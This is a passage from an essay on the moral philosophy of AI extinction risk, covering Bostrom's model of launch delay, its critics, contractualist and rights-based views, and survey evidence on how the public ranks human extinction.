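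A rule for responding to evidence is also more useful than a fixed launch date. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so they test it. They launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario above, when developers start with no idea how high the risk is, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if whoever is in charge is prepared to act on a failed test.

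### Who gains and who loses

How much people alive today gain from delaying AI depends partly on their age. Suppose that a healthy 20-year-old has a 0.07% chance of dying this year and an 80-year-old has a 5% chance. If both care only about their own survival, the 20-year-old should accept a year's delay that lowers the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. The 80-year-old should accept it only if it lowers the risk by nearly five points.

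Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, as prioritarians do, therefore favours moving faster. This is awkward for prioritarians, who usually seem more cautious than utilitarians about risking people's lives.

One reply is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer is no great benefit. The optimal delay would then be significantly longer, since the young would have more to lose and everyone would have less to gain. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Healthy people of that age would presumably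 value their time at least as highly.

Average life expectancy can also rise when most people die. If an AI were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, about 7.8 billion people would die so that 240 million could live much longer. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years, the same as if everyone faced a 97% risk together. Hardly anyone would accept this trade, even though it would leave survivors to rebuild, while a 97% chance of extinction would probably leave none.

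When a reader raised this case online, Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the results are the same, and that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. These are good answers, but they appeal to considerations other than the expected length and quality of life, and his later models also measure mostly length and quality. If those other considerations matter here, they could also count against launching AI at a 20% risk.

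The benefits might be unequal as well. If only one person in ten could get the new medicine, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and the highest acceptable average risk would be 77%. But the other nine would risk their lives without benefiting. Some readers also worried that whoever controlled the AI might use it to dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's formula leaves this out because it assumes that life after a successful launch is worth living.

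Life extension might not arrive at all, or might arrive without superintelligence. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of leading to 1,400-year lives and otherwise changed nothing, the average would again be 176 years, so the 97% result doesn't require confidence in medical progress. The best length of delay depends more on how much life AI would add. If the risk started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, and successful AI gave people only 60 more years, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would be almost 11 years instead of eight months.

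Medical progress from other sources would also justify a longer delay. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He accepts that such progress could greatly change the best date for launching AI, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. This is a serious gap in a paper that models safety progress in such detail, because faster research on ageing might save many of the same people without risking extinction.

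### Caring about the world after us

Someone who counts only people alive today can still care about what those people want, and many of them want the world to outlast them. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their children and grandchildren, but he thinks concern for parents and grandparents roughly cancels it out. That may be true of relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves for a later analysis.

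Häggström objects to this omission in *Full speed ahead!* If we asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he thinks they would find the question absurd and wouldn't name even 1%. He also calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then say he was only exploring a moral view. Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

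Bostrom told other critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it could be part of a more complicated position and was worth examining separately. This is a fair defence of the method, since philosophers often work out what follows from a premise they don't accept, and his earlier papers did the same with the impersonal view. But the paper's abstract compares developing superintelligence to surgery without saying that the comparison depends on the person-affecting view, so Häggström has reason to fear that executives and politicians will remember the comparison without the assumption. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote him this way.

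He answered the point about ordinary people's values by saying that governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now, and much more on citizens alive today. That is true, but someone who cares less about future people still cares whether there are any. Suppose that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. This fairly modest concern for the future would let people wait almost 20 years, about twice as long, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

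In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker favors building AI more strongly than Bostrom does. He accepts that AI might cause extinction, but describes extinction as only the "shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". If we must choose between stopping AI completely and building it at a substantial risk of extinction, he would build it. He believes everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality.

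When people die matters, even though everyone dies eventually. A murderer also only brings forward a death that would have happened anyway, and if AI killed everyone tomorrow, the average person would lose 40 years. Decker's argument depends on the prospect of much longer lives outweighing that loss, and he and Bostrom agree on this point. Decker and Häggström make opposite guesses about what people would accept, and neither offers survey evidence. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk, and complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

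### Five days or 100,000 years

The example programme spends money to lower the risk, but people could also lower it by waiting. If a delay achieved the same reduction of 0.01 percentage points, it would save the same 800,000 expected lives. Suppose that successful AI would prevent all of the 170,000 deaths that now happen each day. The longest delay worth accepting is then:

800,000 ÷ 170,000 per day ≈ 4.7 days

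Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, in which one percentage point is worth more than ten million years, gives a very different answer for the same reduction:

| Reduction in risk | Longest delay if only people alive today count | Longest delay on Bostrom's 2003 reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 4.7 days | 100,000 years |
| 0.1 points | 47 days | 1 million years |
| 1 point | 1.3 years | 10 million years |
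| 10 points | 13 years | 100 million years |

The second set of figures is about eight million times the first. Giving future generations a little weight doesn't close the gap. If we count a single future generation as Jones does, survival is worth three times as much, and the 0.01-point reduction justifies a delay of two weeks.

The forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* says that the belief that AI needs different treatment from other policy questions comes from *Astronomical Waste*. The table supports this claim when the proposed delay is very long and the risk is moderate. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, then even removing that risk completely justifies a delay of only about 13 years for people alive today. To justify waiting a century, someone would have to care about later generations, think the risk is much higher, or doubt that AI would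 save many lives. Yudkowsky and Soares regard disaster as almost certain, so they don't need longtermism to support a ban. Bostrom's basic model also implies that people should never launch AI if the risk is 99% and research can't reduce it.

The same arithmetic doesn't weaken the case for safety work that takes no extra time. If the people saved by the example programme went on to live for 1,400 years, its cost per year of life would fall from about $310 to $9. That doesn't make the programme a better choice than bednets, because a child saved from malaria this year might live just as long. But a failed launch would be a greater loss for people alive today, who would miss centuries of life as well as the decades they already expected.

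How the programme reduces the risk now matters as much as how much it costs. If it pays for better tests while developers are still building the system, people alive today have strong reason to want it. If it works by delaying a successful launch for a week, about 1.2 million people could die waiting, which is more than the programme would save. A longtermist would give a week's delay very little weight.

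## What duties, rights and contractualism say about AI risk

Cost-benefit analysis treats a death from AI like a death from malaria. Many people think it also matters whether somebody caused the death and whether the victim agreed to the risk. If a company's AI kills a man who never used it, his family won't be satisfied to hear that the company's products saved two other people.

A moral view that takes the danger of AI seriously might imply that companies must not create it, that everyone else must help reduce it, or that donors should fund AI safety before malaria prevention. It could imply any one of these without the others. For example, a rule against drunk driving applies to drivers but doesn't settle how much a stranger should give to a road safety charity.

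### Risks that people haven't agreed to

If each person's right not to be killed included a right not to face any risk of being killed, driving would be forbidden, since every trip puts pedestrians in some danger. Requiring consent wouldn't help, because a single pedestrian could stop all driving by refusing. Most people would allow a new flight path that shortened many journeys but added a tiny risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island, an example from *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025).

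A right against *significant* risks of grievous harm is more plausible. In a discussion of pandemic lockdowns, the philosopher Ryan Doody describes a view of this kind, on which nobody has a right to put others at such risk and the state may use force to prevent it. Somebody would have to decide which risks are significant, but if the view is correct, a government could stop a dangerous AI project without infringing the company's rights, and without first comparing the cost per life saved with that of bednets.

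One consideration is the size of the risk to each person. Suppose that traffic gives each person a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. An AI system with a 5% chance of killing everyone would be as dangerous to each person as 500 years of traffic.

AI differs from traffic in other ways that would matter even if the risks were equal. Most people who face danger from traffic also travel by road, while an AI system could kill farmers who had gained nothing from it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often think useful but risky activities are permissible only if the victims receive compensation. A driver's insurer can pay an injured pedestrian or his children. After extinction nobody could pay or receive compensation, so it would have to come in advance, perhaps as a share of the profits. People have also made roads safer by learning from accidents, which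 they couldn't do after an extinction.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests that the prospect of a much longer life compensates people for the risk. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent even when the operation is in the patient's interest, and eight billion people will never all agree. Häggström's compromise is to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though a strict defender of rights could object that a majority can't give away a minority's right not to be killed.

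"Someone else will build the system anyway" is a weak defence for a company, since a man who joins a firing squad can't excuse himself by saying that the squad already had enough rifles. The company has a better defence if it is more careful than its rivals and so lowers the total risk, but it would need evidence that it isn't also making its rivals hurry. Someone with a strict view of rights might still deny that anyone may impose a deadly risk on the public to stop others from imposing a larger one.

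Rights also affect who should pay for the example programme. If AI companies create the danger, they should presumably pay the $10 billion, instead of everyone on Earth paying $1.25. Similarly, when a factory poisons a river, the owner owes the neighbours a clean-up, and neighbours who don't contribute have done nothing wrong. Bystanders may still have a duty to help if it costs them little. But the right not to be killed doesn't settle whether a donor should help possible victims of AI or children with malaria.

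### Comparing complaints one at a time

Contractualism is a way to compare people who would each lose something. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) explains two limits that Scanlon places on the reasons for rejecting a principle. People can't object merely because the world would contain less happiness, and we have to consider each person's objection without adding it to anyone else's.

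Curran illustrates the second limit with a runaway train. A bystander can stop it, which will make the passengers late, or let it run over an unconscious man. With enough passengers, the total inconvenience might be worse than one death, so a utilitarian might have to let the man die. A contractualist compares the man's death with each passenger's delay separately, because nobody suffers the total inconvenience, and so stops the train however many passengers there are.

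Risk makes the comparison harder, because we can judge complaints before (*ex ante*) or after (*ex post*) we know who will be harmed. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a disease that will kill exactly one person in a million. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone who takes it feel sick, and each person would rather run a one-in-a-million risk of death than feel sick. *Ex ante*, everyone has a complaint against the pill, but *ex post*, the person who would die without it has a much stronger complaint against withholding it than anyone has about feeling sick.

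Scanlon's 1998 book mostly judges complaints ex post, while Johann Frick has defended the ex ante approach. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between them as a dilemma. If contractualists look at actual outcomes, they find it hard to justify most public policies, since almost any large policy will harm somebody. If they look only at prospects, it is unclear how their theory differs from cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. On his proposal, people might have a complaint about living under a threat from AI even if AI never killed anyone.

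### The programme and the child

Suppose a taxpayer objects to paying $1.25 for the example programme. Without the programme, each person has an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed by AI. Someone who would pay $700 to avoid that risk, as in the American calculations, has a complaint 560 times as strong as the taxpayer's. Contractualists should therefore support a small tax to fund the programme, perhaps with an exemption for the very poor, even without counting future people.

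Now suppose that a government or donor could spend the same $10 billion on malaria medicine, and that the medicine would lower one particular child's risk of death by half a percentage point. These are the complaints to compare:

| Who complains | What they complain about | Change in their risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| A taxpayer | Paying $1.25 | None |
| Anyone the programme would protect | Going without the programme | 1 in 10,000 |
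| The child | Going without malaria medicine | 1 in 200 |
| Anyone a company exposes to a 5% risk | The company's AI system | 1 in 20 |

Ex ante, the child's complaint is 50 times as strong as that of anyone the programme would protect. It doesn't matter that the programme protects 8 billion people, just as it didn't matter how many passengers were on the train. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a forum post named after the Against Malaria Foundation, applies similar reasoning to charity. It argues that contractualists should look for the spending that meets the strongest relevant claims per dollar, and that individuals' claims to protection from extinction are probably not strong.

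Curran argues that the ex post approach doesn't favour the programme, even though people killed by AI would be just as dead as the child. She imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI research that will halve a one-in-a-million risk to a country of 100 million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but AI will almost certainly kill nobody, and otherwise it will kill all 100 million. Curran therefore treats each of those 100 million deaths as a separate complaint and discounts it by 99.99995%, so the ten patients have the stronger complaints. The same method discounts each complaint in favour of the programme by 99.99%, which makes it no stronger than it was ex ante.

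Independent risks would give a different result. Suppose that faulty AI diagnoses will kill one person in 10,000 over the next decade, at random. We can then expect about 800,000 actual victims, each with a complaint about being killed, so ex post contractualists would take the problem very seriously. They would give much less weight to an all-or-nothing risk of extinction with the same expected number of deaths. This gives some support to critics who put AI's present harms first, even if they accept all the predictions in the danger argument.

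Some philosophers allow us to add up complaints only when they are not too different in strength. They would save ten people from quadriplegia instead of one person from death, but would not let any number of headaches outweigh a death. In a test Curran adapts from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, a man sees a child choking across the road. He should help even though a car might hit him, so his small risk doesn't count against the child's much larger one.

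Curran concludes that tiny risks from AI also fail this test. A 1-in-10,000 risk is less clearly negligible, since it is about the risk of cycling 3,500 miles. It isn't obvious that someone must accept that risk to improve a stranger's chances by 1 in 200. Even if we add up the complaints, malaria comes first, because the same money would save about 2.2 million people from malaria, while the programme would save 800,000.

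### A volcano and a bundle of policies

A theory that ignores numbers can recommend strange choices. If one patient's treatment cost $10 billion, a strict contractualist would have to pay for it instead of the programme. In her chapter, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million people. A government can either remove the danger or treat one man who will otherwise die. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives on average, but the man has the stronger complaint on both the ex ante and ex post approaches. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept.

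She suggests that contractualists could judge disaster prevention as a whole. A country that prepares for many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can be almost sure of saving somebody. She doubts that this reasoning would justify work on catastrophic risks, because each project changes the probabilities so little that we would need an impractical number of them. She also admits that the method could let someone justify a useless project by attaching it to a worthwhile programme.

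However, judging policies together may help the case for AI safety more than Curran allows. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that the right combination of laws and research would cut this to 1%. Each person would have a claim to a nine-percentage-point reduction in their risk of death, which is 18 times as strong as the child's claim to malaria medicine. So a contractualist might put the world's whole response to AI ahead of malaria, unless paying for it would deprive someone of treatment they needed to survive. The same contractualist might tell a donor who can pay for only a small part of that response to buy malaria medicine. The ranking therefore depends on whether we judge the whole response or one donor's part of it.

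A company that exposes everyone to a 5% risk of death gives each person a complaint 500 times as strong as any complaint in favour of the programme. But other people can complain about a ban. Suppose a patient will die this year unless AI discovers a cure, and AI has a 20% chance of finding one. A ban lowers her chance of survival by 20 percentage points. If we compare only individuals' prospects, her complaint outweighs those of 8 billion people who each face a 5% risk of death.

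Contractualists can avoid this conclusion by distinguishing between killing people and failing to save them. Nobody may test a dangerous drug on unwilling strangers, even if it might save a dying patient. So the patient has a weaker complaint against a ban than other people have against the company. The strong demand on developers therefore depends on a right against being endangered, as well as on the contractualist method of comparing complaints.

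### Complaints from people who may never exist

Extinction would also prevent people from being born, and contractualists disagree about whether those people could complain. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. By those reasons, an AI takeover that killed people would be wrong, but a gradual extinction that everybody had freely chosen and that distressed no one would not be.

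She argues that we wrong people by failing to take their interests into account. If we never create someone, no one bears a burden as a result. If possible people had full claims to exist, almost nothing would be permissible, because even everyday choices affect who is born.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They draw on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought existence could be good for someone even though never existing wouldn't have been worse for them. If a child's life would be nothing but misery, we can refuse, for her own sake, to create her. Beard and Kaczmarek think a child who would be glad to be alive could similarly give us a reason to create her. To prevent such claims from making ordinary life impossible, they argue that a claim to exist needn't be equivalent to an existing person's claim to a benefit.

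This reply makes less difference to priorities than it seems. Curran assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same claims to help as we do, but still finds those claims extremely weak because we can rarely do much to change any one future person's prospects. The example programme raises each possible person's chance of existing by 1 in 10,000 at most. A total utilitarian can add up 10<sup>16</sup> of these small claims, but a contractualist can't. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* also identifies this kind of adding as the central assumption of longtermism. A contractualist could therefore agree with Beard and Kaczmarek about possible people and still give to malaria charities.

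### Humanity as something worth keeping

Comparing individuals' complaints seems to leave out part of what is bad about extinction. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen observes that many people think extinction would be a tragedy, but they agree less about exactly why.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagines someone who learns that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after her death. Her own life would be no shorter, but Scheffler expects she would be deeply upset and many of her activities would seem less worthwhile. Starting research on cancer, for example, would have little point if nobody would be alive to use the results. He concludes that much of what matters to us depends on other people living after we die.

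This argument gives people alive today a reason to care about human survival, even if they are fairly selfish. It doesn't require an enormous future, since a few more centuries would be enough to make most medical research worthwhile. But it doesn't tell a donor how to compare a small improvement in humanity's chances of survival with saving children who would otherwise die this year.

Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) considers whether humanity has "final value", meaning value for its own sake. On this view, we should want humanity to continue for much the same reason we want great works of art to last, not to maximize the number of happy lives. Finneron-Burns agrees in *‘Humanity’* that cherishing something doesn't require us to make more of it. People who love the Great Sphinx of Giza want to preserve it but don't need a second one. She points out that humanity is more like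 a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. But a forest doesn't need as many trees as possible, so Frick's reason for preventing extinction doesn't become a million times stronger if the future could hold a million times as many people.

The example programme saves about 1.4 million fewer living people than malaria charities would, but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of preserving humanity. To make up the difference, the final value of humanity's continuation would have to equal that of about 14 billion lives, in addition to the lives of the people AI would kill. Someone might think it is worth that much or more, but Frick's comparison with works of art doesn't give us a figure. Few people would let 1.4 million children die to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk to the Sphinx, though most would presumably do more for humanity.

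Final value is more useful for deciding which AI futures would be bad. Finneron-Burns imagines people becoming so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence and can no longer make art or scientific discoveries. The species would survive, but something important about humanity would be gone. Frick thinks we have reason to make sure humanity survives "in a flourishing state", so he could object to an AI that kept us as comfortable pets, even if nobody had died.

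But the same idea could make replacement by AI seem less bad. Frick values humanity for capacities such as language, moral reasoning and the appreciation of music. Finneron-Burns notes that if we define humanity by its capacities, it could continue without any humans. Whether AI systems could really have these capacities might depend on whether they were conscious, a question that utilitarians also face.

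Owen Clifton raises a different problem for utilitarians in a paper abstract published by Queen's University. He argues that it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one. Total happiness can't explain this difference, because a large enough dystopia might contain more of it than a small utopia.

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives several reasons for protecting humanity. Extinction would kill everyone alive today and prevent a good future. It would also end a partnership between generations, in which our ancestors built up knowledge and institutions and passed them on. By risking extinction, humanity as a whole shows a lack of prudence and patience. And if there is no other intelligent life, we may be the only part of the universe that can understand it or act morally.

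The duty to past generations is to pass on what they left us, since we can't repay them. It doesn't depend on adding up future happiness. A sceptic might say that our ancestors never agreed on a common project and that many would have disliked the world we have made. Even if we do owe them something, it is easier to say what we mustn't do than how much we must spend. If a woman inherits her family's house on condition that she passes it on, she clearly mustn't burn it down, but it is harder to say how much of her income should go on repairs. An AI company that risks ending humanity is more like an heir who risks burning the house down than one who neglects repairs.

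Ord's case is harder to dismiss because he gives several reasons, and someone who rejects one can accept another. But he concludes only that protecting humanity is among the great moral tasks of our time, so a person could agree and still think ending extreme poverty is just as important.

### When the stakes are very high

Greaves and MacAskill offer non-consequentialists a more direct route to the longtermist ranking. Their argument runs roughly like this:

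1. When a great deal of good is at stake, no serious moral rule stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is modest, we ought to choose one of the best available options.
2. Our most important decisions are like this, because some options do far more expected good in the long run than others.
3. Therefore, in those decisions we ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.

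The first premise has wide appeal. Almost everyone would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a drowning child. Giving to AI safety doesn't ordinarily require lying, stealing or killing, so people who believe in strict rules against these things don't seem to have an excuse not to give.

Curran's work suggests that "a great deal of good" can mean either a large benefit to one person or a large sum of tiny benefits to many. The drowning child has a great deal at stake herself. The train passengers' delays may add up to a great deal, but no single passenger has much to lose. Non-consequentialists could accept the first premise for people like the child and reject it for sums of tiny benefits. Curran also draws a stronger conclusion, that we may not be permitted to fund long-term projects when the same money could save people who will otherwise die.

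A defender of Greaves and MacAskill can reply by pointing to the volcano example. If refusing to add up small risks means leaving 10 million people in danger to treat one man, perhaps we should add them up. Curran acknowledges that some readers will take her argument as a reason to give up contractualism rather than longtermism. It still seems to her that a good moral theory should require us to save the man on the track and allow us to deal with catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no theory can consistently do both.

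The first premise also applies only when no serious moral rule stands in the way. It might give a donor reason to fund safety research, but it can't justify a company that endangers everyone to bring about a better future. Greaves and MacAskill could drop this limit and claim that high enough stakes override any rule. But then 10<sup>16</sup> future lives might justify lying to the public or starting a war for a tiny reduction in risk. Special duties create a similar difficulty. If a government owes its own citizens more than it owes strangers, it has to weigh that duty against the good it could do in the far future, and the argument doesn't establish how.

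### Whether every worldview should put extinction first

*Existential risk as common cause*, a forum post from 2018, argues for a similar conclusion from almost any set of values. Someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living, for example, should want to prevent extinction because it would end all art. The same reasoning applies to knowledge, friendship, justice and nearly anything else that people value. As the post notes, this shows only that extinction would be bad. Preventing it would be the top priority only if it were also fairly likely to happen fairly soon and we could do something about it.

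There is another condition, which we can see by offering the art lover the example programme. Suppose that the world has two million working artists. Instead of funding the programme, she could use the $10 billion to pay another 20,000 artists $50,000 a year for ten years, which comes to 200,000 years of work. If she cares only about the next 40 years, the programme protects an average of just 8,000 years of artists' work:

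2,000,000 artists × 40 years × 0.0001 = 8,000 years of work

The programme is the better choice only if art would otherwise continue for more than 1,000 years and she values art made in the distant future as much as art made today. So she has to add up value across a long future, even if she doesn't care about happiness. The post acknowledges that its argument covers different goals within consequentialism but not other kinds of moral theory.

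The post lists many exceptions. Some people are exempt because of their factual beliefs, such as those who are almost certain that nothing can prevent extinction. Others put people close to them far ahead of any number of strangers, or are egoists, although the post notes that Scheffler thinks even egoists should care. The list also includes people who think life is bad overall, those who worry more about futures full of suffering, and those who reject the use of expected value in moral decisions. Someone who wants a certain amount of a good thing and doesn't care about having more may also be exempt.

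Commenters suggested further exceptions. One followed the philosopher Epicurus, who held that death is not bad for the person who dies. Someone who agrees with him should probably put improving lives ahead of saving them. Another pointed out that the argument also works in reverse, because extinction would end all cruelty and injustice as well as all art. The author replied that most people think the good in life outweighs the bad. A Christian commenter thought looking after the distant future might be partly God's job.

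The author planned to exempt people with person-affecting views, but decided that they might have to act too if the risk of extinction within a lifetime was about 1%. One commenter doubted this, citing an estimate that it costs $100,000 to save a present life, while another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 per life for work on AI.

Together, these exceptions probably include a large part of the world's population. It is therefore false that every worldview should put existential risk first, although people with very different values do have some reason to prevent extinction.

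The most important exception is for people who "honour" their values instead of "promoting" them, a distinction the post takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who promotes honesty might tell one lie to prevent five others, while someone who honours it refuses to lie. The post suggests that Kantians, Aristotelians and some religious believers may be exempt, unless they have a specific duty to prevent extinction. But the exemption helps donors much more than developers. A woman who honours human life may be free to give her money to a hospital instead of an AI safety institute, but she is not free to take a job that puts everyone's life in danger.

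## What surveys and public statements show about people's reasons

People who reject utilitarianism can have reasons based on rights, fairness or love of humanity to fear AI. That doesn't tell us how many people have such reasons, or how high they rank the danger. Psychologists have surveyed the public, though mostly about human extinction in general rather than AI. Other researchers have studied why experts disagree about AI, and many thousands of people have signed statements about it.

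### Whether the last deaths are the worst

Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only extinction rules out later generations.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a similar comparison, but replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. In a world of 8 billion, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the rest adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths should think the first step, from nobody to 80%, is four times as bad as the second, from 80% to everyone. A total utilitarian who expects 10<sup>16</sup> future lives should think the second step is over a million times worse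 than the first.

The researchers surveyed 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students, and gave different groups different versions of the question. They also surveyed 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table shows how many thought the final step was the worse one, out of those who had ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst:

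| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
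| It kills people, and survivors would eventually reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. When people have less reason to think about victims, or more reason to think about the future, more of them treat extinction as a special kind of loss. Sterilization did not have a statistically significant effect on the Americans' answers.

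Most people's first answer is therefore closer to counting deaths than to counting future lives. Still, in a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and the average rating of how strongly humanity needs to prevent it was 6 out of 7. When Schubert and colleagues asked the same people whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.5, close to the neutral score of 4. So the public's wish to prevent extinction doesn't seem to depend on the total utilitarian's premise that adding happy people makes the world better, although those who accepted that premise were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad.

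The answers about utopia don't clearly show that people become longtermists once they think about it, because that version also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who values humanity for its own sake, as Frick does, could give the same answer as a total utilitarian.

Most of the committed group judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting, which suggests that concern for future generations helps motivate people who put existential risk first. However, the researchers recruited this group through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups. Its members may have learned the view after joining the movement, and people who work on AI safety for other reasons would probably not have seen the survey.

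### A priority, but not the top one

People can think extinction would be terrible without thinking that preventing it should come first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked about both questions in five studies between 2022 and 2024, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In a survey of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

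But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average. Healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order came higher, and transport and car crashes came lower. The two groups answered in different years, but the results more likely differ because the first group had nothing to compare extinction with. When pollsters ask only whether AI risk should be a priority, the results will probably overstate how high people would rank it.

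Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction is this century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority. Americans' median answers were 5% and 30%. In a survey of 143 people in China, the medians were 15% and 40%.

Anyone who multiplied probabilities by 10<sup>16</sup> lives would set a far lower threshold. Even a 5% chance of killing 8 billion people means 400 million expected deaths. But the threshold question leaves out how much anyone could reduce the risk, so participants who doubted that people could do much had a reason to give a high number. In the first American survey, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but the researchers didn't ask by how much.

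Among the same Americans, the median participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction, and guessed that it now spends 2%. Ord, a leading longtermist, suggested about 1% in the longer term, so people can want far more spending than he does without ranking the cause first.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but barely affected how they would divide resources between extinction and issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching one group to calculate expected value and told them to apply it. The training didn't change their priorities. Their median estimate of the chance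 of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group.

If most people ranked causes the way the priority argument does, at least one of these experiments should probably have had an effect. The researchers allow for other explanations, such as participants not knowing how to apply the training to extinction, or already reasoning in roughly this way.

The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, break a duty to protect future generations and cause pain to the people who died. These reasons were not especially utilitarian. A utilitarian would care about the pain, but the duty is closer to Ord's idea of a partnership between generations than to a concern for total wellbeing.

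### Headlines about extinction

Even if few people rank extinction first, hearing about it might make them care less about the harm AI does now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this part of the Distraction Argument in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Different groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

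The headlines about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the two experiments that measured it. They didn't consistently reduce concern about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In one experiment, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the larger experiment that followed, it rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

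This is good evidence that people can worry about both. It is weaker evidence that governments and foundations can address both, because their time and money are limited. A committee that could regulate biased hiring software may spend the year on superintelligence instead, even if voters care about biased software as much as ever.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview show that often covers science and technology, to find out whether moral views explain disagreement about AI. They used language models to break the guests' arguments into five types of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and evaluations. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked their work against the source and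 produced the final version. The models also filled in premises that an argument needed but the guest had left unstated.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, because AI will improve gradually and good systems will defend people against bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible, because AI systems will modify themselves and humanity won't get a second chance after a fatal mistake.

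Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In the 82% of pairs where the conclusions conflicted, they looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other disagreements. On average, 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts and 19% were about current facts. Only 11% were about values, fewer than the 17% expected from how often values came up in the arguments.

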